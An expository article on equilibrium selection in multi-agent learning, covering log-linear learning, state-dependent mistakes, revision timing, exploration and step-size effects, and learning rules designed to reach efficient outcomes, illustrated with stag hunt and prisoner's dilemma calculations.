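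In a potential game this rule has a stationary distribution that the analyst can write down directly. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, state it as

μ(a) = e^(βΦ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βΦ(b)),

where Φ(a) is the potential of the joint action a and the sum covers all joint actions.

For two stag hunters, the potential is 3 at hare–hare, 1 at stag–stag and 0 at a mismatch, since a lone stag hunter gains 3 by switching to hare and a lone hare hunter gains 1 by switching to stag. At a temperature of 0.5, β is 2:

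| Outcome | Potential | Weight e^(2Φ) | Long-run share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 403.4 | 97.7% |
| Both hunt stag | 1 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Each mismatch | 0 | 1 | 0.24% |

The formula holds because play moves between any two neighbouring outcomes equally often in each direction. The pair is at stag–stag in 1.79% of rounds. From there, a particular hunter revises half the time and then picks hare with probability 0.119, so this move has probability 0.0596 and happens in 1.79% × 0.0596 = 0.107% of rounds. The resulting mismatch occurs in 0.242% of rounds and returns to stag–stag with probability 0.440, so the reverse move also happens in about 0.107% of rounds.

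As the temperature falls, the pair spends nearly all its time at the outcome with the highest potential, which in this game gives both hunters less than stag–stag would. Maddux and colleagues would still call this outcome an "efficient" Nash equilibrium, because they use the term for any potential maximiser. The term fits when a designer has chosen payoffs so that the potential rises with welfare. For example, if each hunter received the average of the two payoffs, that average would itself be a potential, and the pair would spend 87% of its time at stag–stag under the same rule and temperature.

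In the population of twenty, log-linear learning makes all-hare even harder to leave relative to all-stag. The first player to switch away from all-stag loses 1 in payoff, and the next four lose 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 3. The fifteen players who switch away from all-hare lose 3, 2.8, 2.6 and so on, for a total of 24. The resistances are now these total losses instead of the numbers of switches, 5 and 15.

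A taste for risk can reverse both results. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang prove that sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the payoff-dominant equilibrium under either kind of mistake, though how risk-seeking they must be can depend on the kind. In a large population of identical stag hunters, uniform mistakes favour stag if a hunter would give up a certain hare for a 50% chance of a stag, while log-linear mistakes favour it only if the hunter would give up the hare for a chance of about 39%.

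### Bergin and Lipman's objection

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, questioned the assumption that agents make mistakes at the same rate in every state. If mistakes are experiments, hunters who earn 4 have less reason to experiment than hunters who earn 3. If mistakes are miscalculations, agents should make more of them in complicated situations.

Suppose hunters err at rate ε when hare is the best response and at the lower rate ε^α when stag is. Leaving all-stag takes five mistakes, so it now has resistance 5α, while leaving all-hare has resistance 15. Stag therefore becomes the stochastically stable outcome if α is above 3. With error rates of 10% when hare is the best response and 0.01% when stag is, the population spends more than 400,000 times as long at all-stag as at all-hare.

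Bergin and Lipman prove this in general. For any process without mistakes and any long-run distribution it could have, including one that puts all its weight on a single strict equilibrium, some choice of error rates makes the process with mistakes settle on that distribution as the rates all go to zero. Rare mistakes therefore narrow down the predictions only if the analyst restricts how error rates vary from state to state.

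Their result needs some error rates to vanish faster than others. If errors on the stag side are always a fixed fraction of those on the hare side, the resistances stay at 5 and 15, and hare is selected in the limit. However, the limit can mislead when agents make errors at an ordinary rate. If errors are a thousand times rarer on the stag side and the hare-side rate is 5%, the population still spends about 200 times as long at all-stag as at all-hare. All-hare becomes the more common state only once the hare-side rate falls to around 3%.

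The natural response is to model where the errors come from. Blume's log-linear rule does this by tying each error's probability to the payoff lost. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, instead let agents choose how much effort to spend on avoiding errors. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) reports that their model implies lower error rates at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. It attributes this result to agents' attention to payoff losses rather than to the cost of the effort. In the stag hunt, a lone deviator loses 3 at all-hare and only 1 at all-stag, so hunters put more effort into avoiding errors at all-hare.

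This defence works for slips but is less convincing for deliberate experiments, which an agent may make because it is dissatisfied with its current payoff. Bergin and Lipman also cite later work by Blume in which a state's error rate falls quickly with the number of past visits. Many outcomes can then persist, because a population that happens to spend its early rounds in one state experiments less and less there. A designer can also exploit the link between payoffs and experimentation. Wang and Wu use it to favour equilibria that are good for the worst-off agent, which can mean collusion. They also show that giving players different exploration rules can change which equilibria are selected in the long run.

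Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, build a model in which noise comes mainly from the learning itself. Now and then an agent compares its recent payoff with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, the agent drops its action and copies a random member of the population, with a small chance of a copying error. Because payoffs depend partly on luck, an agent can easily abandon the better action.

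For a large population, they show that the action selected in the long run is the one with the lower average log probability of being abandoned, averaging over all possible shares of stag hunters. If the probability of abandoning an action falls linearly from 1 at a payoff of 0 to 0.1 at a payoff of 4, the averages are −0.74 for stag and −1.12 for hare, so hare is selected again. But stag would be selected if a hare were worth less than 2.33, whereas uniform mistakes favour stag only below 2. For hare values between 2 and 2.33, these agents reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it is risk-dominated. When almost everyone hunts stag, few hunters are disappointed, so the population rarely moves far from all-stag.

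So the case for predicting hare is fairly strong in this stag hunt, where its risk advantage is large. The case is much weaker in games where the two equilibria are almost equally risky. In those games, an analyst should find out what the agents' deviations depend on before making a prediction.

### Who revises, and when

Log-linear learning also assumes that only one player revises at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) analysed other schedules in *The logit-response dynamics*. They replace the resistance of a transition with its waste, the total payoff that revising players give up by not choosing best responses, and then look for the tree with the smallest total, as before. Under general schedules, the process does not always select the states that maximise the potential.

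A small game from their later note, *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (2016), shows how this can happen. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 unless both choose B, in which case both earn 0. If they revise one at a time, they almost never play B together when the noise is slight. If both revise in every round, they play B together more often. After a round in which both played A, each is indifferent and picks A or B with equal probability, so a quarter of the time both choose B. In the long run they both play B in one round out of nine, however slight the noise, although this outcome minimises the potential and is not an equilibrium.

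The prediction for the stag hunt is less sensitive to the revision schedule. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer report that potential maximisers are selected under any schedule in symmetric two-action games where each player's gain from an action rises as others adopt it. The schedule still changes the exact shares. If the two hunters at temperature 0.5 revise simultaneously, they spend 96.0% of rounds at hare–hare and only 0.04% at stag–stag, down from 1.8%. Mismatches rise from 0.5% to 4.0%, because mismatched hunters now often swap actions instead of ending up on the same one.

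Their 2016 note also gives a weaker guarantee for a broader set of games. Suppose best responses by one player at a time can lead from any state to a strict equilibrium, and every player sometimes revises alone. Then only strict equilibria are stochastically stable under softmax choice, whatever other revisions the schedule allows. This guarantee does not determine which strict equilibrium the players reach.

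Differences in how often players revise affect the long run less than simultaneous moves do. According to *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012), when players revise one at a time in a game with an exact potential, the stationary distribution does not depend on how often each player revises. A hunter who revises nine times as often as the other gains no influence over the outcome. In a game without an exact potential, *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) finds that unequal revision rates change the long-run distribution.

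### How long the long run is

A stationary distribution describes what happens over unlimited time. To see whether it is relevant, suppose the hunters all start by hunting stag, err 1% of the time and each revise once a second on average. The table gives the average wait until the population falls into the hare basin and settles there. The second column is for the population above, in which anyone can meet anyone. The third is for hunters arranged in a ring who play only with their two neighbours.

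| Number of hunters | Everyone meets everyone | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.4 days | Under 30 seconds |
| 40 | About 700 years | Under 30 seconds |

Doubling a well-mixed population raises the number of mistakes needed from 5 to 10 and makes the wait about 100,000 times longer. With twenty hunters, returning from all-hare takes about 10²⁰ times as long as reaching it, the same ratio as between the two states' probabilities in the stationary distribution.

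Binmore and Samuelson therefore distinguish the long run, in which a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on its starting point, from the "ultralong run", in which it has moved between equilibria often enough that its starting point no longer matters. If forty well-mixed hunters start at all-stag, the basin map correctly predicts that they will stay there for any period that matters to them, even though all-stag is not stochastically stable.

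The source of the noise also affects how long agents take to leave an equilibrium. In one example from Binmore and Samuelson, 100 agents err with probability 0.001, and an action becomes the best response once 33 others take it. Agents who otherwise always play best responses take about 10⁷² periods to leave the worse-protected equilibrium, while agents who learn noisily take about 300,000. The noisy learners need only one copying error to reintroduce the missing action, and bad luck and imitation can then spread it until the population leaves the equilibrium.

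Lower noise makes a prediction sharper but slower to come true. Two log-linear hunters who start at stag–stag reach hare–hare after an average of 18 rounds at a temperature of 0.5, 112 at 0.25, and about 44,000 at 0.1. The delay can be worse with many players. Maddux and colleagues bound the time log-linear learning needs to get close to the highest potential. For general potential games, their bound grows exponentially with the number of players. They argue that some such growth is unavoidable, because finding the maximum of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete, and there is no known efficient method for such problems. If the players are interchangeable and the accuracy is fixed, the bound grows only polynomially.

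Glenn Ellison showed that local interaction can remove most of the wait. In the ring, a stag hunter with one neighbour on hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so switches to hare. When everyone hunts stag, a single mistake is therefore enough to start the move to hare, provided that a neighbour revises before the mistaken hunter switches back. Hare then spreads in both directions until it covers the ring. In a larger ring, hare has further to spread, but there are also more mistakes from which it can start, and one is still enough. In Ellison's comparison for 100 agents and a threshold of 33, cited by Binmore and Samuelson, halving the error rate roughly doubles the wait when agents meet only two neighbours, but multiplies it by more than eight billion when everyone meets everyone.

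Local interaction also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection. In *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove that in games played with neighbours, any given pattern of state-dependent error rates selects the risk-dominant equilibrium once the population is large enough. On the ring, for example, a hare hunter switches to stag without a mistake only if both neighbours hunt stag, so at least every second hunter must make a mistake for the population to leave all-hare. With 20 hunters, that takes ten mistakes, while one is enough to leave all-stag. If errors at all-stag occur at the rate ε^α and all others at the rate ε, stag is selected only if α exceeds 10. With 100 hunters, α must exceed 50.

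## Setting step sizes, timing and exploration

Developers usually choose step sizes, exploration rates and starting values to make learning fast or stable. These settings can also move the boundaries between basins, so the same kind of agent can reach a different equilibrium in the same game.

### Partial updates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, study learners that each keep two tables of value estimates. The acting table determines what the learner does, and the valuation table holds what it is finding out. Play runs in batches of many rounds:

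1. During a batch, the acting table stays fixed, and the learner makes epsilon-greedy choices from it with exploration rate ε.
2. After each round, the learner moves the valuation estimate for the action it took towards r + γV. Here r is the payoff and γ the weight on future payoffs, as in Q-learning, but V is the next state's average value to a learner that keeps exploring, instead of the value of the best action there.
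3. At the end of the batch, the learner moves its acting estimates a fraction α of the way to the valuation estimates. With a fixed probability λ, it skips this step.

With α = 1 and long batches, the learner switches straight to a best response. Engineers often use a smaller α because it makes learning more stable. Martucci and colleagues prove that in weakly acyclic games, learners with any α between 0 and 1 are very likely to reach an equilibrium if the batches are long enough. This is an equilibrium among strategies that all explore at rate ε. The definition of these equilibria doesn't involve α, so α can only affect which one the learners reach.

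Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each learner remembers only whether both players cooperated in the last round. That gives two states and four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger (cooperate only after mutual cooperation) and its reverse. Take the payoffs from the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 3 and its partner 0. Against a grim-trigger opponent, the value of defecting minus the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is

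1 − γ(1 − ε)(1 − ε/2)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The 1 is the immediate gain from defecting, and the fraction is the expected future loss. Grim trigger is a best response to itself only if the loss exceeds the gain, which for ε = 0.1 requires γ above 0.57. All-defect is the only equilibrium below that threshold, while both players using grim trigger is also an equilibrium above it.

Other payoffs can also put an upper limit on γ. If the four payoffs are 0.8, 0.2, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.2, the two equilibria coexist only for γ between 0.34 and 0.96. Above 0.96, a learner facing grim trigger would cooperate even after a defection, in case the other player explored cooperation at the same moment. But the best response to a player who always cooperates is to defect, so all-defect is again the only equilibrium.

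When both equilibria exist, full updates lead to cooperation from a quarter of starting points. The best response to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best response to each of the other three strategies is to always defect. In one of the 16 strategy pairs, both players already use grim trigger. In six pairs only one player uses it, and the outcome depends on which player switches first, with each equally likely to do so. The other nine pairs lead to all-defect. The cooperative share is therefore (1 + 6/2)/16 = 1/4.

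With partial updates, a learner switches only when the gap between its estimates for the two actions reaches zero. If α is small, a gap of size g moving toward a target of size h on the other side of zero takes ln(1 + g/h)/α updates to reach zero. Learners therefore switch sooner when the target is larger.

Suppose one learner always defects, the other uses grim trigger, and α = 0.01. In the mutual-cooperation state, each starts with a gap of 1 in favour of its current action. The defector's target is the expression above, and the grim-trigger player's target is 1 in favour of defection. At γ = 0.6, the defector's target is 0.115 in favour of cooperation, so it would need about 227 updates to switch. The grim-trigger player needs about 69, so it switches first and both end up defecting. At γ = 0.95, the defector's target is 4.6 and it switches first, after about 20 updates, so both end up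 using grim trigger.

The table applies the paper's formulas for very small α and λ to this game, with ε = 0.1:

| Starting point | Full updates | Slow updates, γ = 0.6 | Slow updates, γ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One defector, one grim-trigger player | 50% reach cooperation | 6% | 89% |
| All starting points | 25% | Between 13% and 51% | Between 26% and 65% |

Slower updating can favour either outcome. For any α and λ between 0 and 1, Martucci and colleagues prove that the size of the cooperative basin is between 1/16 and 3/4 whenever both equilibria exist. The range is so wide because a partial update can change a learner's action in one state before the other. A learner moving from always cooperating to always defecting may pass through grim trigger. Two such learners can both stop there, although full updates would take them to always defecting.

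The true basin need not be close to either of these bounds. In one of the simulated settings, slow updating raised the cooperative share from a quarter to around 60%. The simulations compute each batch's result exactly, as if batches were infinitely long, so they leave out sampling noise.

### Sampling noise

Noise can matter as much as the step size. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies similar learners that remember both players' last actions. This memory adds a third equilibrium, win-stay lose-shift, in which players cooperate after both cooperated or both defected. It sustains cooperation better than grim trigger because two players who both defect return to cooperating in the next round.

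With full updates and no sampling noise, at most 1/64 of starting points lead to this equilibrium. The share rises to between 40% and 50% when the step size and exploration rate are both below about 0.1, and to over 80% when the learners instead estimate values from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The shares at all-defect and grim trigger first grow and then shrink, which suggests that noise pushes learners out of those equilibria more easily. A basin map computed without noise would not show this effect.

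Exploration can also remove an equilibrium altogether. In one of their games, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner gets −0.2. Their formula implies that win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is above 0.60 when the exploration rate ε is 0.1, and above 0.93 when ε is 0.3. When ε is 0.4, it is not an equilibrium for any γ below 1.

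### Raising and lowering exploration

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse what happens when the exploration rate changes during learning. They use smooth Q-learning, a continuous version of Q-learning with softmax choice. With time rescaled, its equation is

ẋᵢ/xᵢ = (πᵢ − π̄) − T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ),

where T is the exploration rate. The payoff term is the replicator equation, and the other term pushes the agent towards using all actions equally. When T is positive, the agents come to rest at quantal response equilibria, where each plays a softmax response to the others with β = 1/T.

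For two stag hunters with the same T, these equilibria satisfy

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 4x − 3,

where x is the probability of hunting stag. At T = 0.2, there is a stable equilibrium at x = 0.992, another very close to 0, and an unstable one at 0.829 between them. As T rises, the stag equilibrium moves down and the unstable one moves up. They meet near x = 0.925 when T is about 0.279, and above that rate neither exists. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation.

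Suppose the hunters settle on stag at T = 0.2 and a developer then raises T to 0.3. The stag equilibrium has disappeared, so the hunters drift to hare. If the developer later returns T to 0.2, they stay at hare, because that equilibrium is still stable. The final settings are the same as the original ones, but the outcome is different. (If the increase is brief enough, the hunters may not have time to leave the stag basin.)

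The same procedure cannot move them from hare to stag, because even extreme exploration only raises the probability of stag towards 1/2, well below the 3/4 threshold. For the same reason, programs that start with heavy exploration and slowly reduce it will settle on hare. If a hare were worth 1, they would settle on stag instead.

One hunter's exploration alone can cause the change. Suppose hunter 2 hardly explores and hunter 1's exploration rate, T, rises. Once T exceeds 1/ln 3, or about 0.91, hunter 1 will hunt stag with probability below 3/4 even if hunter 2 always does. Hare then becomes the better choice for hunter 2, and hunter 1 follows.

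Leonardos and Piliouras prove that enough exploration by either player, later reduced to zero, leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action coordination games where both players have the same better reply to an opponent who plays each action half the time. They also prove that a period of exploration can multiply or divide every player's eventual payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

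In the battle of the sexes, which equilibrium the players reach depends on both players' exploration schedules. In one version of the game, one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 1.5 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. Player 1 used the same schedule in two runs, raising exploration and then lowering it. Player 2 followed that schedule in one run and steadily reduced its exploration in the other, and the two runs ended at different equilibria.

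Exploration can also make the starting point irrelevant. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove) studies networks of players whose payoffs, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. Such games can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs. If every player keeps a positive exploration rate, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and smooth Q-learning approaches it exponentially fast from any start that gives every action some probability. At low exploration rates, this equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium, so exploration in effect selects a Nash equilibrium. If some players don't explore, there can be several resting points, or play can cycle.

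### Taking several settings to their limits

Theorists often remove the effect of exploration and noise by taking them to zero. When they take several settings to their limits, the order can affect the result. Nicole and Sollich found this in a model of many traders who repeatedly choose between two markets (*Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning*, 2018).

A trader's average payoff depends on the ratio of buyers to sellers in each market. The Nash condition can therefore fix the average share of each class of traders at market 1 without fixing what any individual does. An average of 70% could mean that every trader goes there 70% of the time, or that 70% of traders always go and the rest never do. Traders could also go with different probabilities, with some still randomising.

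The traders in the model keep a score for each market and choose by softmax. They reach a Nash equilibrium only in the combined limit of three settings. Their memory must become long, so that luck averages out. The softmax parameter β must become large, so that they nearly always choose the market with the higher score. Finally, α, which controls how fast a market's score fades while the trader is not using it, must go to zero.

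Nicole and Sollich take the long-memory limit first, so α (the rate at which scores fade) goes to zero before β (how sharply traders choose) grows. All traders in a class then use the same mixed strategy. If β instead grows while α shrinks more slowly, the class splits into groups with different habits, because the value of α at which the split appears falls roughly exponentially as β grows. Even a very slow fading of scores is therefore enough to divide traders who choose sharply. An analyst who treats a small α as zero could predict the average correctly but get individual behaviour wrong.

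### Relative speed

If one agent learns much faster than another, it settles into a best response before the slower one has moved far, so the slower agent's starting point decides the outcome. In the stag hunt, a very fast hunter chooses stag if the slow hunter's initial probability of choosing stag is above 3/4, so the stag basin covers 25% of starting points. With equal speeds, it covered 8.3% under best-response dynamics and 16.1% under replicator dynamics. A tenfold difference in speed already expands the basin under best-response dynamics to about 20%.

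Speed also affects who benefits when players prefer different equilibria. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed in *The Red King Effect* that when two species cooperate, the one that evolves more slowly can get the larger share of the gains.

The speed at which each group learns can decide which equilibrium they reach. Suppose members of two groups meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. A generous player always gets 2. A selfish player gets 3 if the other is generous and 0 if both are selfish, so being selfish is the better choice only if more than 2/3 of the other group is generous. In each pure equilibrium, one group is generous and the other selfish. If both groups start half generous, both move towards generosity. The faster group passes 2/3 first, which makes selfishness the better choice for the slower group. When the speed difference is very large and all starting points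 are equally likely, the slower group ends up with the higher payoff from two-thirds of them.

The advantage shifts to the faster group if a generous player gets 1 instead of 2. Selfishness is then the better choice once more than 1/3 of the other group is generous, and the faster group gets the better share from two-thirds of starting points. So an agent's owner can't assume that either slower or faster learning is always an advantage.

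### Simultaneous and staggered updates

The two hunters swap stag and hare forever only because they revise simultaneously. If they take turns, they settle after one change, with both hunting hare if the stag hunter revises first and both hunting stag if the hare hunter does.

In larger systems, timing can affect whether cooperation survives. Nowak and May (1992), in *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, simulated players on a grid who played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and then copied their highest-scoring neighbour, unless their own score was higher. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly shifting patterns. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, replied that the coexistence depended on everyone updating at the same moment. When they let players update one at a time with the same payoffs, defection took over the whole grid.

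Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer answered in 1994 that cooperation can survive staggered updating for other payoffs. Still, a simulator's default timing can produce a result that would not appear in a system without a common clock. The same problem may arise when simulating firms whose programs change prices at different times.

### Starting values

Starting values matter most for agents that learn only from the actions they take. Suppose two identical Q-learning hunters always take the action they rate higher, with a step size of 0.1. If all their estimates start at 0 and both try hare first, each rates hare at 0.3 and stag at 0, and neither ever tries stag. If all their estimates start at 10, every payoff lowers the estimate for the action taken, so both hunters keep trying both actions. Because they are identical, they always hunt stag together, and their estimate for it never falls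 below 4. After about twenty hare hunts each, their estimate for hare is below 4, and from then on they hunt only stag.

This success depends on the hunters trying stag at the same time. Each time one hunts stag alone, its estimate of stag's value drops towards 0. High starting values encourage agents to try every action, but do not ensure that they try the cooperative one together.

The way a program draws random starting values can change a basin's measured size. The 6% and 89% in the prisoner's dilemma table are for gaps between estimates that are uniformly distributed. If the program draws the estimates themselves uniformly, small gaps are more common, and the figures become 7% and 86%. Using different ranges for the two learners has a larger effect. At γ = 0.6, drawing the grim-trigger player's gaps from a range ten times as wide as the defector's raises the cooperative share from 6%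 to 57%, because that player takes longer to give up on cooperation.

To find out which of these settings matters in a particular system, an analyst can change one at a time while holding the game and everything else fixed:

| Setting | What it can change | How to detect the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step size | Basin sizes, in favour of either equilibrium | Run the same starting points with full updates and with small ones |
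| Batch length | How often noise moves agents out of an equilibrium | Lengthen the batches, and check whether outcomes still change late in the run |
| Exploration rate | Which equilibria exist, and where agents remain after a temporary increase | Raise the rate slowly, lower it again, and compare behaviour at the same rate on the way up and down |
| Fading of untried actions | Whether agents with the same average behaviour split into groups | Plot each agent's strategy as well as the average |
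| Relative speed | Whose starting point decides the outcome, and who gets the better share | Swap the agents' speeds |
| Update timing | Whether play settles, and whether cooperation survives | Compare simultaneous updates with updates in random order |
| Starting values | Which basin the agents start in, and which actions they ever try | Change the range and distribution of starting values, for all agents and then for one |

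## Choosing a learning rule that reaches a better equilibrium

A designer who controls every agent and knows every payoff can compute the best equilibrium and program the agents to play it. Learning rules are useful when the designer controls the agents but doesn't know the game. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, give the example of a wind farm. The turbines affect one another's wind in ways that engineers understand poorly, and no turbine has access to the others' settings. The designer wants each turbine to learn from its own output and the whole farm to eventually produce as much power as possible.

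### Stating the target

The designer first has to decide what "better" means. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C, and the game has a strict equilibrium wherever their choices match:

| Both choose | Payoffs | Total | Lower payoff | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 and 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The potential is 0 when the choices differ, so a player who alone deviates from one of these equilibria loses an amount equal to the potential there. A designer who wants the highest total payoff should aim for A, and one who cares most about the worst-off player should aim for B. Log-linear learning with little noise would lead to C. In the stag hunt, stag has the higher total payoff (8 against 6) and the higher payoff for the worst-off player (4 against 3), but hare has the higher potential.

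The designer also has to decide whether the outcome must be an equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff but is not an equilibrium. This matters if the agents will keep learning from their own payoffs after the designer has finished, but it may not matter to someone who owns both players and can stop them from defecting.

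### Trial and error with moods

Marden and colleagues' rule requires an agent to see only its own payoffs, which must lie between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. With n agents, a small number ε and a constant c larger than n, the rule works as follows:

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that it tries a different one with probability ε^c.
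2. If its action and payoff both match the benchmarks, it stays content.
3. If either differs, the agent adopts the new action and payoff u as its benchmarks. It stays content with probability ε^(1 − u) and otherwise becomes discontent.
4. A discontent agent chooses at random in every round, and becomes content with its latest action with probability ε^(1 − u).

Agents therefore settle more readily on actions that pay well. Marden and colleagues prove that, as ε goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at the joint action with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. For example, they almost always cooperate in the single-round prisoner's dilemma.

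The proof compares trees of resistances. One experiment can make every agent discontent, so leaving any settled state has the same resistance, c. For the agents to settle on a joint action, each must accept its payoff there, and the resistances of these acceptances add up to n − W, where W is the total payoff. The joint action with the highest total payoff is therefore the easiest to settle on.

The theorem requires interdependence, which means that whatever everyone is doing, any group of agents that leaves someone out can change the payoff of someone outside the group. The stag hunt fails this condition because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other hunter does. Counting resistances shows that the rule selects hare. A single experiment can break up two stag hunters, because the other hunter's payoff drops from 4 to 0 and that hunter becomes discontent. When one of two hare hunters experiments,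 the other still earns 3 and stays content. The experimenter soon settles on hare again, so the pair can reach stag only if the second hunter also experiments before that happens.

A tiny change in payoffs reverses the result. If a hare were worth 3.1 to a hunter whose partner hunts stag, each hunter's action would always affect the other's payoff, so the theorem would apply and the learning rule would select stag. This sensitivity is also a problem in practice, because content agents react to any change in payoff, and random variation in a turbine's output would keep making the turbine discontent.

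Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed a related rule that selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, again under interdependence. The rule adds two moods, watchful and hopeful, so that agents don't react to a single unusual round. If a content agent's payoff falls when it hasn't experimented, it becomes watchful, and it becomes discontent only if its payoff is below the benchmark again in the next round. If its payoff rises, it becomes hopeful, and it raises its benchmark if the improvement lasts another round. A content agent experiments with probability ε, and can adopt the new action only if it gives a higher payoff. At an equilibrium, no agent can raise its payoff by experimenting alone, so agents need at least two experiments to leave.

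In a game with no pure equilibrium, this rule favours joint actions that have a high total payoff and give agents little to gain from deviating. Pradelski and Young point out that the rule compares payoffs across agents, so multiplying one agent's payoffs by ten gives that agent more influence over the outcome.

In one example, two players each earn 40 if both choose A and 50 if both choose B. If their choices differ, the player who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. The rule selects B even though A is risk-dominant. Leaving either equilibrium has resistance 2, but once both players are discontent, settling on B has resistance 0.10, compared with 0.12 for A.

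That difference is enough to select B in the limit, but it is very small. It multiplies the odds in favour of B by ε^(−0.02), which is only 1.15 when ε is 0.001 and doesn't reach 10 until ε is 10⁻⁵⁰. The designer can make agents' willingness to settle depend more steeply on payoff. But at the steepest slope that the theorem's conditions allow in this game, a factor of 10 still requires ε to be about 10⁻⁸, and players would then stay at each equilibrium for something like 10¹⁶ rounds. (Pradelski and Young don't claim that their conditions are the least strict possible.)

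### Exploring less when payoffs are high

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, designed a belief-testing rule of the same type as Wang and Wu's. It selects the equilibrium whose worst-off player earns the most. Agents must know their own payoff tables and see what the others do. Play runs in epochs of many rounds:

1. Each agent holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a softmax response to it throughout the epoch.
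2. At the end of the epoch, each agent decides at random whether to test its belief against the actions it saw.
3. If the belief is too far from the observed frequencies, the agent draws a new belief at random.
4. If the belief passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(U). Here U is the payoff the agent expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1.

Beliefs that don't fit the others' behaviour soon fail a test, so agents stay for long only at approximate equilibria. They leave one only if some agent explores. Its new strategy can contradict what the others believe about it, and they then reject their beliefs too. Once everyone is drawing beliefs at random, the agents can reach any equilibrium without further exploration. The resistance of leaving an equilibrium is therefore the lowest f(U) among the players there, whichever equilibrium they reach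 next.

Yang and Wu use the same stag hunt as an example, with f(U) = U:

| Equilibrium | Resistance to leaving, belief testing | Resistance to leaving, log-linear learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 1 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | Not a resting state |

We again compare trees to find the stochastically stable state. The tree rooted at stag has a total resistance of 3 + 3 = 6, and the other two each have 4 + 3 = 7, so the learning rule selects stag. At ξ = 0.1, a hunter whose belief passes the test explores with probability 0.0001 at the stag equilibrium and 0.001 at the hare equilibrium, so the pair stays about ten times as long at stag as at hare.

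Log-linear learning selects the hare equilibrium because its resistances depend on what a hunter would lose by deviating, whereas the resistances in Yang and Wu's rule depend on what the hunters already earn.

Giving agents different functions f changes which equilibrium the learning rule selects. Yang and Wu show this in a battle of the sexes with two equilibria, which pay the players (2, 1) and (1, 2). If both players use f(U) = U, the lower of their two f values is 1 at either equilibrium, and they spend most of their time at these two. If player 2 instead uses f(U) = U − 0.1, it explores slightly more often at every payoff. The lower value drops to 0.9 at player 1's favourite equilibrium but stays at 1 at player 2's favourite, so in the long run they play player 2's favourite.

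The theorem's conditions are far from practical. For equilibria accurate to within 0.1 in the stag hunt, they require each hunter to choose its belief from a grid of about 22 million points. At ξ = 0.1, each epoch would have to last more than 10¹⁶ rounds. A coarser grid and shorter epochs might work well enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Games with changing states

Many agents face situations that depend on what they did earlier. A firm that sells out today, for example, has less stock to sell tomorrow. Game theorists model this as a stochastic game, in which the players' joint action determines both their immediate payoffs and the probability of each possible next state.

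*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use rules for one-shot games in stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. A critic estimates each agent's total payoff from each joint action in every state and stage, which is the immediate reward plus the average value of what follows. An actor then treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies a rule such as log-linear learning or Marden and colleagues' rule.

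The original theorems assume fixed payoffs, but the estimates change while the agents learn. Zhang and colleagues handle this by working backwards from the last stage. Nothing follows that stage, so its payoffs are fixed and the original theorem applies. The average value of reaching it therefore converges, so the payoffs at the stage before it also converge. The same argument then applies to each earlier stage, back to the first. As a result, log-linear learning selects the policy with the highest potential, if the stochastic game has a potential. Marden and colleagues' rule selects the policy with the highest total payoff, and Pradelski and Young's selects the best equilibrium.

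Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a two-stage stag hunt. Two hunters who both choose stag at both stages get 3.75 each. A hare takes only one stage to catch and is worth 2, which the hunters split if they both choose hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on hare, while the rule from Marden and colleagues concentrated on stag, as the theory predicts.

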